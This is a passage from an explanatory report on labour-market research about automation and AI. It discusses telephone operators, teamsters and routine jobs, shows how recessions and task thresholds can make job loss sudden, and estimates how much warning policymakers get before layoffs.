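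Training could also increase if machines save the best experts enough time supervising each project that they can take on more projects. In the example, each expert would need to run a third more projects to employ four novices again, and with a larger increase they would train more people than before. New tasks that require novices have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of training better, but there is little direct evidence on whether novices are moving to weaker mentors, beyond anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Studies of earlier downturns show that starting work in a weak job market can have lasting effects on earnings and skills.

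The model assumes that people can learn tacit knowledge only from other people. At the call center described earlier, the AI assistant helped new agents most, which suggests that AI can pass on some of what experienced workers know. If it can do so in other occupations, losing time with mentors would matter less. The shortage might also never appear if AI can do the experienced workers' jobs by 2036, although those workers could then lose their jobs.

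If Ide is right, employment figures are a poor measure of this loss. All 100 novices in the example have a job before and after the machines arrive, and output rises in the first period. The loss appears only in the next generation, as slower growth.

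## How past occupations shrank as fewer people entered them

Occupations often shrink because fewer young people enter them, while most existing workers stay until they retire or leave for other reasons. Three American examples show how long this can take. Most jobs driving horse-drawn wagons disappeared within about twenty years. Routine office and factory jobs declined over more than thirty years, and the last local telephone operators worked until 1978.

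### Telephone operators, city by city

In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born women with a job were telephone operators. AT&T hired mostly from this group and hired no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so far more women worked as operators at some point than held the job at any one time. At that rate, a company had to hire 400 operators over a decade to keep 100 positions filled. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14% of the women in this group born around 1900 were operators at some point.

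AT&T took decades to start automating, but the change in each exchange was sudden. Once the company had installed the equipment and handed out dial telephones, engineers needed only a few minutes to disconnect the old switchboard and connect the machines. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually switched all at once.

Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare them. They worked out the dates from a 1937 AT&T list and more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers, which usually reported the change because subscribers had to know when to start dialing. Using every census from 1910 to 1940, they compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. The Danish chatbot study used the same before-and-after method, but compared workplaces instead of cities.

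The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had picked cities where young women's prospects were already changing. AT&T mostly picked larger cities, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before the switch, employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar paths in both groups of cities. The timing also depended partly on chance, because AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

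In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The census takes place only every ten years, but cities switched in different years, so each census recorded some of them soon after the switch and others much later. The number had already dropped in cities that had switched within the two years before a census.

The national figures looked very different. The table combines AT&T's records with census counts of operators in the telephone industry.

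| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T telephones with a dial | Very few | 32% | 60% |
| All operators | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Young, white, American-born women | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| All other operators | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |

The number of telephone operators grew by 35% in the 1920s, even as machines took over nearly a third of AT&T's telephones, because the network was still expanding. Nothing in the 1930 national total suggested that the occupation would shrink. Over the next decade, the total fell by 16%. The number of young women fell by about 60%, while the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose by almost half. AT&T still needed experienced staff for long-distance and information calls. The Depression probably added to the shift, since people keep their jobs when few others are available.

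### What happened to the operators and to those who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next. Researchers usually link census records by name, birthplace and year of birth, but this fails for women who changed their names when they married. They therefore used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their ancestors. A user whose grandmother was an operator in 1920 can attach both that record, under her maiden name, and her 1930 record, under her married name.

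This made it possible to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years, roughly one in six of those in the cities studied. Women whose descendants research their family history aren't typical, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss. They compared operators with other working women from the same neighborhood who were similar in age, background and family situation, then checked whether the gap between the two groups was different in cities that had switched to dial. A local slump would affect the neighbors too, so it wouldn't distort the result.

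Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Without the switch, only about a quarter would have stayed that long, so the switch reduced the number who did by about a third. Women over 25 were hurt most. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, a drop equal to more than half of the operator jobs they lost because of the switch.

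Operators of any age who were still working ten years later were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Typical pay in their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. These averages include many women who would soon have left the job anyway, so the loss must have been larger for those who wanted to stay. A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they were displaced, 51 had work, including 18 at the telephone company, but many of the 51 had been unemployed for a time or earned less than before.

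Women who reached working age after the switch did better. For every 1,000 young women at work in a city, about 15 fewer were operators after the switch, but about 8 more worked in restaurants and 5 more as typists or secretaries. The share of young women with a job did not change. Office jobs paid about as much as operator jobs, and restaurant jobs paid less. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, moved mainly into restaurants.

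The estimate showing that employment held steady is imprecise. If none of these women had found other work, the share of young women with a job would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. The estimated change is almost exactly zero, but by the usual statistical standards it doesn't quite rule out a fall of that size. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign of lower wages, but they couldn't exclude a change of up to 10% in either direction. The growth in restaurant and office jobs is therefore important separate evidence that the women found other work.

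Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients once the telephone company no longer competed for the same young women. This is the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and in these cities it created jobs within a few years. But in the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Cities with a lot of manufacturing, which employed mostly men, also created fewer new jobs for young women.

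### Horse teamsters and obsolescence rents

Telephone operators lost their jobs on a specific date that local newspapers could report. Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, could see for years that motor trucks were coming, but they couldn't tell when. As early as 1895, Thomas Edison said it was only a matter of time before every large city had motor trucks.

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) models an occupation for which demand will fall permanently at some unknown date. People work for two periods, choose an occupation at the start and find it hard to change later. Young people who join now may still be there when demand falls, so fewer of them join at the old wage. Employers then have to pay more to fill the jobs, and the extra pay is the obsolescence rent.

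A small example shows how much more a risky occupation might have to pay to attract new workers. Suppose other jobs pay 100 per period, and there is a one-in-four chance that demand for wagon drivers collapses before the second period, cutting their pay to 60. A young person who becomes a driver earns the current wage *w* in the first period and can expect to earn 0.75*w* + 0.25 × 60 on average in the second. To match the 200 that other jobs pay over two periods, *w* has to be about 106. If the chance of a collapse rises to one in two, *w* has to be about 113.

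An older person with only one period left to work faces no such risk and will take the job for 100. A wage of 106 makes wagon driving just good enough for the young and clearly attractive to older people who can switch to it. The occupation shrinks, its pay rises and its workforce ages while demand for its work is still as strong as ever. When demand collapses, pay falls below its eventual level because too many people are stuck in the occupation.

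Cavounidis and colleagues compared these predictions with census records and truck registrations.

| | Male teamsters | Registered trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 408,000 | Almost none |
| 1910 | 422,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1920 | 351,000 | Just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 178,000 | About 3.5 million (1929) |

"Obsolescence Rents: Teamsters, Truckers, and Impending Innovations" dates the period when people expected trucks to replace horse-drawn wagons to about 1910 to 1919. Trucks were improving but were still expensive, and roads were poor. The First World War showed what trucks could do, and afterward the army sold many of its own to civilians. The number of teamsters, who drove the wagons, halved in the 1920s.

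Young men had already begun to avoid becoming teamsters. Using linked census records, Cavounidis and colleagues found that men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the next decade at only about two-thirds the rate of men who were 20 in 1900. Young teamsters also became less likely to stay in the job, while the oldest men became more likely to enter it. In the 1920s, about 13% of the youngest men who left the occupation became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of the oldest.

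The evidence on pay is weaker, consisting of union wage rates in five cities from 1913, when the threat was already visible. Compared with pay in similar trades, teamsters' pay rose from 1917, peaked in 1919 and then fell below its earlier level. Only the 1919 increase is close to statistically significant, and wartime demand for haulage could have caused it. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that rail freight was roughly flat in those years, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

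The workforce of dressmakers and milliners (hat makers) aged in the same way, although there are no good wage records for them. Their number rose slightly between 1900 and 1910, to about 435,000. But over that decade, the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in these trades fell from 8.6% to 5.0%, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.3% to 4.8%. Factory-made clothes replaced most of their work after 1910.

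If the model is right, rising pay can be a bad sign for an occupation. Employers would complain of a shortage, and a government that responded by training more workers would be preparing young people for jobs about to disappear. In 2021, the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, reported a record shortage of truck drivers, with rising pay and an aging workforce. The shortage could reflect strong demand for haulage, or young people's fear of self-driving trucks. Cavounidis and colleagues confirm that truck drivers have aged since 2006, but surveys differ on whether their number has fallen.

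Pay, employment and the age of new workers together are more informative than pay alone.

| What is happening | Pay | Employment | Age of new workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for the work is growing | Rises | Rises | Same or younger |
| Young people are avoiding the occupation | Rises | Falls | Older |
| Employers are hiring fewer beginners | Flat or falls | Falls | Older |

In the Stanford payroll study, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but their starting pay shows no clear link to exposure. That fits a cut in hiring better than a drop in the number of young people seeking these jobs, which should have raised pay. But both could be happening, with opposite effects on pay. If some students avoid programming because they expect AI to take it over, the number of young programmers would fall even at firms that wanted to hire as many as before.

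### Routine jobs since the 1980s

Economists call a job routine if people can do it by following well-defined procedures. In practice, this covers most sales and office work and most jobs in factories, construction and transport. At the peak before 1980, about 36% of Americans aged 16 to 75 had a routine job. By the end of 2012, 27% did. Most of the decline happened in recessions from which these jobs never fully recovered.

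Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, asked whether people were leaving routine jobs faster or entering them more slowly. They used the Current Population Survey to calculate how often people moved between routine jobs, other jobs, unemployment and being outside the labor force (neither working nor looking for work) from 1976 to 2012. They then recalculated routine employment over time with some of these rates held at their level before the decline. If routine employment falls less in the recalculation than it actually did, changes in those rates explain the difference.

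| Rates fixed at their earlier level | Share of the decline avoided by early 2007 | Share avoided by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labor force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs out of the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Routine employment fell more because unemployed people found it harder to get routine jobs than because more routine workers became unemployed. Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed explain almost none of the decline. In the late 1970s, about 23% of unemployed people who had last worked in a routine manual job found another one each month. Between 2009 and 2012, only 14% did. Among unemployed sales and office workers, the monthly rate of return to such work fell from 16% in the 1980s to 8%. For people from other kinds of jobs, the equivalent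 rates fell by only about 3 percentage points.

Entry into an occupation can fall because fewer newcomers get a first job there, or because fewer experienced workers get back in after losing one. Both reduce the number of workers without any rise in layoffs.

Small changes in these rates add up because so many people are outside the labor force and the effect repeats every month. In the late 1970s, 1.2% of people outside the labor force started a routine manual job each month. After 2009, 0.8% did. With about 300 of every 1,000 people aged 16 to 75 outside the labor force, that drop meant about one fewer person per 1,000 starting such a job each month.

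Most of the change came from people aged 16 to 34. When Cortes and colleagues held the rates constant for this group alone, they got most of the effect of holding them constant for everyone. An aging and better-educated population explains up to about 30% of the decline in routine manual jobs but less than 10% of the decline in routine sales and office jobs.

Slower entry, however, became the main cause of the decline only with the recession that began in late 2007. A second version of the exercise allows for changes in the population's age and education. In this version, people leaving both routine jobs and the labor force explain 27% of the decline up to 2007, more than slower entry does. The three rates together explain 50% of the decline by 2012 instead of 64%, so a large part remains unexplained.

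Before 2007, unemployed routine workers made up for most of the lost opportunities in routine work by moving into other kinds of jobs. Factory and construction workers moved mainly into sales, office and service jobs, while sales and office workers more often moved up into professional and managerial jobs. After 2009, both groups spent longer without work. As with the telephone operators in the Depression, a weak economy made it much harder to find other work.

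These results show how routine jobs declined, but not that machines caused the decline. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that advances in automation alone explain a relatively small part of it. Moving production abroad is another possible cause and could reduce entry in the same way.

### When adjustment waits for a new generation

An economy can adjust to a new technology by moving existing workers into the jobs that benefit from it, or by waiting for young people to train for those jobs while older people retire from the others. In a general model by the economists Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, whether the adjustment has to wait depends on how specific the required skills are, meaning how much they differ from the skills people already use elsewhere.

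If the skills are general, people of any age can move to the new jobs, and the change is over within a few years. If they are specific, few experienced workers can move, so employers compete for people with the right skills and pay in the new jobs rises sharply. The high pay leads young people to train for these jobs, and pay falls as each new generation arrives. The more specific the skills, the larger the early gap in pay and the longer the change takes.

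An occupation shrinks more slowly when its workers leave only by retiring. Suppose it has 100 workers with ages spread evenly over a 40-year career, so 2.5 retire each year, and technology will eventually reduce the number needed to 50. If 50 workers can easily move to other work, the occupation can shrink as soon as employers want it to. If nobody can leave before retirement and no young people join, shrinking takes 20 years. If young people keep joining at half the old rate, which is enough to maintain an occupation of 50 in the long run, it takes 40 years.

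Real workers are more mobile than that, as the 40% turnover among telephone operators shows. But the example explains why a study of the first few years after a technology arrives may capture only a small part of its eventual effect. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar tested their model on the spread of information technology in developed economies. Employment in jobs that rely on cognitive skills rose strongly among younger generations but not among older ones. They conclude that these skills are quite specific, so the adjustment is slow.

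The teamsters partly fit this pattern. Driving a truck meant learning to run and maintain an engine, and a 1909 article in *Scientific American* warned that two weeks at the factory would not turn a stable hand into a competent driver. The teamsters who became truck drivers were mostly young. Telephone operating and secretarial work were much more alike, since both required clear handwriting, accuracy and politeness, and young women moved quickly into secretarial work.

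How quickly employment adjusts to AI depends on which skills workers need. Workers of any age can learn the basics of using a chatbot because they can type ordinary sentences, so the model predicts fast adjustment where those skills are enough. In Denmark, some chatbot users have already moved into IT support. But if AI reduces the need for office workers while nursing or electrical work grows, the skills needed are very specific, and the adjustment may not happen until people who are still at school start work.

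In the model, the new technology also stays much the same after it arrives, so young people can tell which skills to learn. AI is improving every few months, so a student starting a four-year degree can't be sure that the skills it teaches will still be scarce at the end. That uncertainty could slow the adjustment further, because it gives young people less reason to invest in any particular skill.

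### How far the comparison with AI goes

Total employment was a late sign of decline for both operators and dressmakers, and it may be for occupations exposed to AI. In the Stanford study, total employment in the most exposed occupations has grown even though fewer young people work in them. Dressmaking looked similar in 1910. But economists study operators, teamsters and dressmakers because these occupations collapsed. A fair test would also include occupations where fewer young people joined for some years and numbers later recovered, as happened to some jobs after recessions. Past collapses alone can't show how likely an occupation is to collapse when its number of young workers falls.

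The biggest difference is how many occupations AI affects at once. Telephone operating made up about 2% of young women's jobs in the cities Feigenbaum and Gross studied, so the rest of the local economy could absorb those who would otherwise have become operators. More than half of the young workers in the Stanford study were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because exposure to AI doesn't necessarily lead to job loss. But the office work that many would-be operators took instead is now among the work most exposed to AI. Young people who can't find office jobs may have to search more widely than would-be operators did, in occupations that need different skills or pay less.

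The people who would otherwise have become operators also found work quickly because employers in other occupations wanted workers like them. Health care and some skilled trades have similar demand today, but a young person who had planned to become a programmer may not be qualified for either. A recession could also make those jobs scarce just when people need them, as happened in the cities hit hardest by the Depression.

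These episodes are a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take. AT&T had to install machines in every exchange, and trucks needed better roads, while a new AI model is available almost everywhere on the day it comes out. Feigenbaum and Gross argued in early 2024 that most automation today would unfold more slowly than the switch to dial, which would give future workers more time to choose other careers. Slower change is likely where firms have to reorganize work before AI can take it over, but less likely where AI can do the whole job with little reorganization, because many firms could then switch in the same year.

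AI also has no single arrival date like the day a city switched to dial telephones. Researchers can't easily find towns that AI has not reached, so they compare firms or occupations that use it to different degrees, and the results are harder to interpret. Workers have no date to plan around either and, like the teamsters, have to guess when the new technology will be good enough.

When telephone exchanges switched to dial service, experienced women operators suffered lasting losses, while later generations mostly found other work. AI has so far had the opposite effect. Since 2022, employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI has held up, while beginners have had a harder time. One reason is that dial service took over the operators' central task in a single day, whereas AI has mostly taken over parts of jobs. If AI agents learn to do whole jobs, experienced workers could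 face the same losses as operators over 25, many of whom were no longer working ten years later.

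## When gradual job loss turns sudden

Firms that shrink through attrition can cut their workforce for years without dismissing many people. But a recession can push many firms to lay off staff within the same few months. Job losses can also speed up once AI can do the last tasks that kept people in a job, or once firms run mostly by AI can undercut firms run by people.

### Routine jobs disappeared in recessions

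Routine jobs in the United States declined largely because fewer people entered them, but the decline was very uneven. Between 1990 and 2017, routine employment fell by about a quarter relative to the population. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012, later updated) found that 88% of the fall happened during recessions or in the six months before and after them. Those periods cover only about six of the 27 years.

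After the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, routine employment started to recover within seven months. After the recession that ended in 2009, it kept falling, and by the end of 2017 it was still 3.9% below its level when the recession ended. Routine jobs made up about half of all employment, so this held back total employment. Jaimovich and Siu calculated how soon total employment would have started growing again if routine jobs had recovered as they used to.

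| End of recession | Months until employment grew | Months if routine jobs had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 |

The economists Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan offer a less dramatic explanation. They found that middle-skill occupations have always been more sensitive to recessions than others, partly because many of these workers are in volatile industries such as manufacturing and construction. Jaimovich and Siu reply that manufacturing accounts for only 37% of the routine jobs lost since 1990, and construction for 6%. Total employment would still have been slow to recover even if manufacturing alone had recovered as it used to.

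Job losses can cluster in recessions even if technology replaces people at a constant pace. Suppose technology removes 1% of an occupation's jobs every year. For eight good years, rising sales add 1% a year, so employment stays flat. Then a one-year recession removes another 8%, and employment drops by 9%. The whole decline happens in the recession, although technology had the same effect every year. We therefore can't conclude from the 88% figure that recessions speed up automation. But even if recessions don't speed it up, many people lose their jobs at the same time, when few employers are hiring.

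### Why firms reorganize in a slump

Economists have several reasons to think that recessions speed up automation. Reorganizing work takes people away from production, which matters less when demand is low. A firm with 100 workers that assigns ten of them to redesign its processes loses about a tenth of its output during a boom, but loses almost nothing if orders have already fallen by a tenth. Managers who spent the boom looking for customers also start paying more attention to costs.

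Layoffs are easier to justify in a slump too. Staff expect them, and the colleagues who remain are less likely to leave because few other firms are hiring. Fewer workers quit, so some firms that relied on attrition to shrink turn to layoffs. Tight credit makes firms want to save cash quickly. It also makes expensive machinery harder to buy, but it is less of an obstacle to buying AI subscriptions.

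Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for signs of such reorganization in nearly 100 million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared US metropolitan areas that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with areas where it was milder. In hard-hit areas, the share of ads with education and experience requirements rose by about 5 percentage points (16%) more, and the share listing cognitive or computer skills rose by 2 to 3 points more. Most of the difference remained at the end of 2015, when these areas had largely recovered. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in computers and other equipment.

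In hard-hit areas, layoffs from routine manual jobs rose sharply and employment in those jobs stayed low. Clerical and sales employment there did not fall relative to other areas, but employers asked for more skills and pay rose modestly. Since AI mainly affects office work, a recession might change who gets office jobs more than how many there are. Higher experience requirements would again hurt beginners most.

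In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance give a simpler reason for the higher requirements: employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work. They found larger increases in states and occupations where the supply of available workers had grown more. They also studied US troop withdrawals, which brought more job seekers into the market for reasons unrelated to employers' technology. Choosiness probably explains part of the increase, but it doesn't easily explain why the same firms kept their requirements high after workers became scarce again, or why they bought more computers.

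The evidence is weaker outside the United States. Graetz and Michaels (2016), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. After 1985, output recovered more slowly than before, but employment did not. Industries with many routine tasks had deeper recessions than others, but this was already true before 1985. Only the US results broadly match those of Jaimovich and Siu. Since other rich countries had similar technology, American institutions may have played a part. One theory is that weaker unions made it easier for US firms to replace workers in a slump. Graetz and Michaels used annual data on whole industries, which could hide changes within an industry or over a few months.

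There is also some early evidence about AI from the German survey by Rost and Stephany, in which 41.9% of firms whose revenue had fallen and was likely to fall further expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of other firms. Struggling firms would probably hire fewer people even without AI, so some managers may be wrongly attributing the cuts to it.

AI could also cause the recession. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a crash in AI investment starts a downturn and firms respond by replacing workers with AI. This is plausible because a crash would stop many data centers from being built but leave existing models available. The risk is not remote, since the forecasting firm Oxford Economics thinks the US economy looks increasingly late in its cycle, as reported in *The seeds of the next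 recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026).

### The last task

Job losses could come suddenly, even in a healthy economy, if AI's abilities cross a threshold. By the earlier formula, the firm with 100 workers would end up with 100 × (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*) workers, where *a* is the share of tasks that AI does for free and *e* is the price elasticity of demand. The table shows what happens to the firm as AI takes over more of the work.

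| Share of tasks AI does | Workers if *e* = 0.5 | Workers if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 71 | 141 |
| 80% | 45 | 224 |
| 90% | 32 | 316 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When AI does nine of ten tasks, the price falls by 90%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as much, and since each unit needs a tenth of the labor, the firm employs about 316 people. At 0.5, sales only triple, and 32 people are enough. Once AI does the tenth task too, the firm needs nobody, however much it sells. (The formula itself stops working at this point if *e* is above 1, because the price is zero.)

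The market where AI created the most jobs would also lose the most if AI learned to do the last task, and strong job growth doesn't show that the last task is safe from automation. But the boom in the right-hand column needs two unusual conditions. The elasticity of demand has to stay high while the price collapses, and in Bessen's industries it fell as goods became cheap. Wages also have to be nearly the firm's only cost. If they are 60% of costs, AI doing 90% of the tasks cuts the price by only 54%, and even at an elasticity of 1.5 the firm employs 32 people, compared with 316 if wages were its only cost. A long boom followed by a collapse is therefore most likely in work such as programming or translation, where wages are most of the cost.

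The formula treats all tasks as independent. When output is the product of the tasks' qualities, as in the O-ring model of Gans and Goldfarb, the last task becomes more valuable as AI takes over the rest. Suppose quality is proportional to the time a worker spends, and AI does three of a job's four tasks. The worker can then spend all day on the fourth task instead of a quarter of it, and do it four times as well. The table shows the value of the output as AI improves, with the output of a worker without AI set to 1.

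| Quality of AI's work, compared with the worker's before AI | Worker and AI | AI alone | Difference the worker makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Twice as good | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Three times as good | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| Four times as good | 256 | 256 | 0 |

In this example, better AI makes the worker more valuable for a long time, because good work on the other three tasks raises the return to doing the fourth one well. The worker's value then disappears in a single further step, when AI can match a person who spends all day on the fourth task. Real jobs are less extreme, because four times as much time rarely gives four times the quality, and customers won't pay 256 times as much for a better report. But the example shows how a worker's pay can rise and their job can seem secure shortly before it disappears.

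Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar result for chains of steps that AI completes in one run with a single check.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a worker ten minutes by hand. AI can do one or more steps in a single run, and the worker then spends six minutes checking the run, however many steps it has. If anything is wrong, the AI redoes the whole run. If AI gets each step right half the time, the repeated checks take longer than doing the work by hand, so the worker still spends 50 minutes. At 70%, the best plan is two runs, of two and three steps, and the worker spends about 30 minutes on checks on average. At 90%, AI can do all five steps in one run, and checking takes about 10 minutes on average. Improvements up to about 55% don't change the worker's time, and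 the next 35 points cut it by 80%.

Firms may not act on such an improvement immediately. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which each job keeps its existing tasks, from a long run, in which firms change how tasks are divided among jobs. Headcount is more likely to change when firms do this, so job losses could come in a wave some time after AI crosses the threshold.

### Firms run mostly by AI

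*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models what happens if AI agents can form firms without people as well as work with people in the same firm. In the model, a firm's output depends on how well its members do their tasks (competence) and how well they work together (coordination). Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its size makes it less productive.

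One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and the writers have the reverse, so a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both. The coordinators are weak at both tasks but help others work together. Firms can also run any number of copies of an AI, each costing as much as the lowest wage people will accept.

In one scenario, a firm uses AI alongside people, and AI's skill in both coding and writing rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm replaces its coders and writers, whose number falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero when AI's skill reaches about 3.3.

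In the other scenario, AI's skill stays at 4 and only its coordination improves. Coders and writers score 0.75 for coordination. Until AI's score reaches about 0.85, human teams are cheaper and all twelve specialists have jobs. Just above that, AI-only firms become cheaper, every human-only firm closes, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

At that point, AI is still worse than the human team at the tasks, but an AI-only firm outperforms it because AI copies work together better. In the model, the best size is about eleven copies for an AI-only firm and six people for a human team, and the larger size makes up for AI's lower skill.

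Job loss is gradual when managers in mixed firms decide whether one more copy of the AI is worth more than one more person, because the answer changes a little at a time. It can become sudden when customers compare the prices of whole firms, because a slightly cheaper firm can take all the sales. The reasons firms prefer attrition to layoffs then no longer protect workers. A new AI-only firm has no staff to dismiss and no severance to pay, and an old firm that wants to keep its people can't if it has no customers.

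The drop from twelve to zero is partly a result of the example's simplicity, since all the human teams have the same costs and so fail at the same moment. In a real industry, the least efficient firms would fail first, and others would keep customers through reputation, long contracts or licensing rules. The change could still be much faster than attrition, but it would probably take years. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

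They also think AI agents are still poor at working together, and that this helps explain why AI has had little effect on employment so far. In 2025 tests, teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks because of misunderstandings, lost information and faulty checks. Models have improved a lot since then, but in September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to agents working together, and the rest to single agents working for longer.

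Competition can also speed up layoffs among ordinary firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose an economy has ten firms, and each can save 30 by replacing a worker with AI. Each replaced worker then spends less, which lowers every firm's profit by 5. A firm that replaces a worker gains 30 and loses 5, so it goes ahead whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each gains 30 but loses 50.

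This trap depends on the spending disappearing. In practice, the money firms save goes to their owners or, through lower prices, to their customers, and both spend part of it. Many displaced workers also find other jobs. The argument is strongest when layoffs come quickly and new jobs are scarce, as in a recession, when lower spending would lead to further layoffs.

### Which occupations could be near a threshold

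Imas thinks the number of tasks in a job matters more than its AI exposure score. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's twenty tasks still has to employ the worker for the other nineteen. If it spends the same amount to automate a worker's only remaining task, it saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have the most reason to invest in automating jobs with very few tasks, or jobs where AI already does all but one.

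His examples are truck drivers and warehouse workers, who don't score especially high on AI exposure. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes the job is mostly driving, because other people do the loading and planning. Companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks commercially on a limited set of routes. Management consultants score high on exposure, but their work combines at least seven or eight tasks, including research, data analysis and persuading clients.

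By the same reasoning, the exposed office jobs closest to a threshold are probably those with one or two main tasks, such as data entry, transcription and answering routine customer questions. But even in a simple job, the last remaining task can be hard to automate. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes jobs where AI does most of the work and people handle exceptions, check results or supervise. It also describes firms that reversed automation when quality or reliability fell too far.

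Software development is harder to classify. Developers do many different tasks, which protects them. However, automated tests make code easy to check, so AI can do many steps in a row without a person. A new software company also needs little equipment or permission to start. Law and medicine are better protected, because only licensed people can do some of the work.

Researchers can't tell from employment figures alone whether an occupation is near a threshold, since in the examples above the number of jobs or the worker's value can rise until just before it. A more useful measure would be the share of cases that AI completes without anyone checking or correcting the result. In customer service, a rise in that share from 50% to 90% would be a much stronger warning than the same rise in the share of agents who use a chatbot. To detect competition from AI-run firms, researchers could compare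 those firms' prices with the wages human-run firms pay for the same service, and count closures among firms that don't use AI.

The next recession will test whether downturns speed up AI automation. If they do, employment in jobs exposed to AI should fall more than in other jobs in the same industry, and stay lower after sales recover. A steady decline could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to check whether the firms that cut staff were increasing their use of AI at the time, much as Hershbein and Kahn did with computers. If firms that replace whole teams with AI often rehire within a year or two, that would suggest instead that AI was less ready to replace those teams than managers thought.

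## How much warning policymakers have

Firms that shrink through attrition put off layoffs, which gives governments some time to prepare. The warning window is the time between the first reliable sign that AI is affecting jobs and the start of layoffs, when help must already be in place. Help will arrive late if passing and delivering a policy takes longer than this window.

Suppose 8% of workers in an occupation leave each year, and AI reduces the need for labor there by 3% in the first year, 6% in the second and 12% in the third. Firms can absorb the first two reductions by not replacing everyone who leaves, so layoffs begin after 24 months. If researchers take 12 months to detect the change, policymakers have 12 months of warning. If Congress and the agencies then need 18 months to pass a law and get help to workers, help arrives 6 months after layoffs begin.

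All of these numbers are assumptions, and the table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Months until layoffs | Months to detect | Months to deliver | When help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 12 | 18 | 6 months late |
| 20% of workers leave each year | 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 months early |
| A recession brings layoffs forward a year | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 months late |
| Better data halve the detection time | 24 | 6 | 18 | On time |
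| The program already exists | 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 months early |
| Detection takes 33 months | 24 | 33 | 18 | 27 months late |

Higher turnover gives only one extra year because the yearly fall keeps doubling. By the fourth year the fall is 24%, more than attrition can absorb even at 20%.

The 33-month figure comes from a real case. The employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and their peers opened after November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented it in August 2025. This figure probably overstates the delay, because factors other than AI seem to explain the earliest part of the gap. The delay was about 19 months if counted from the start of 2024, when the declines became statistically significant under the broadest adjustments. More than a year after the study came out, economists still disagree about the cause, so if detection requires evidence strong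 enough to persuade a legislature, it hasn't happened yet.

Governments can also be slow to carry out the policies they announce. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to collect data on AI and jobs. In April 2026 the department still expected to open it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Retraining or income support would usually also need money from Congress.

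The calculation also covers only people who already have jobs. People who would otherwise have been hired are harmed as soon as hiring slows. If detecting the problem takes 12 months and delivering help takes another 18, the help reaches them 30 months after the harm begins.

### Indicators from earliest to latest

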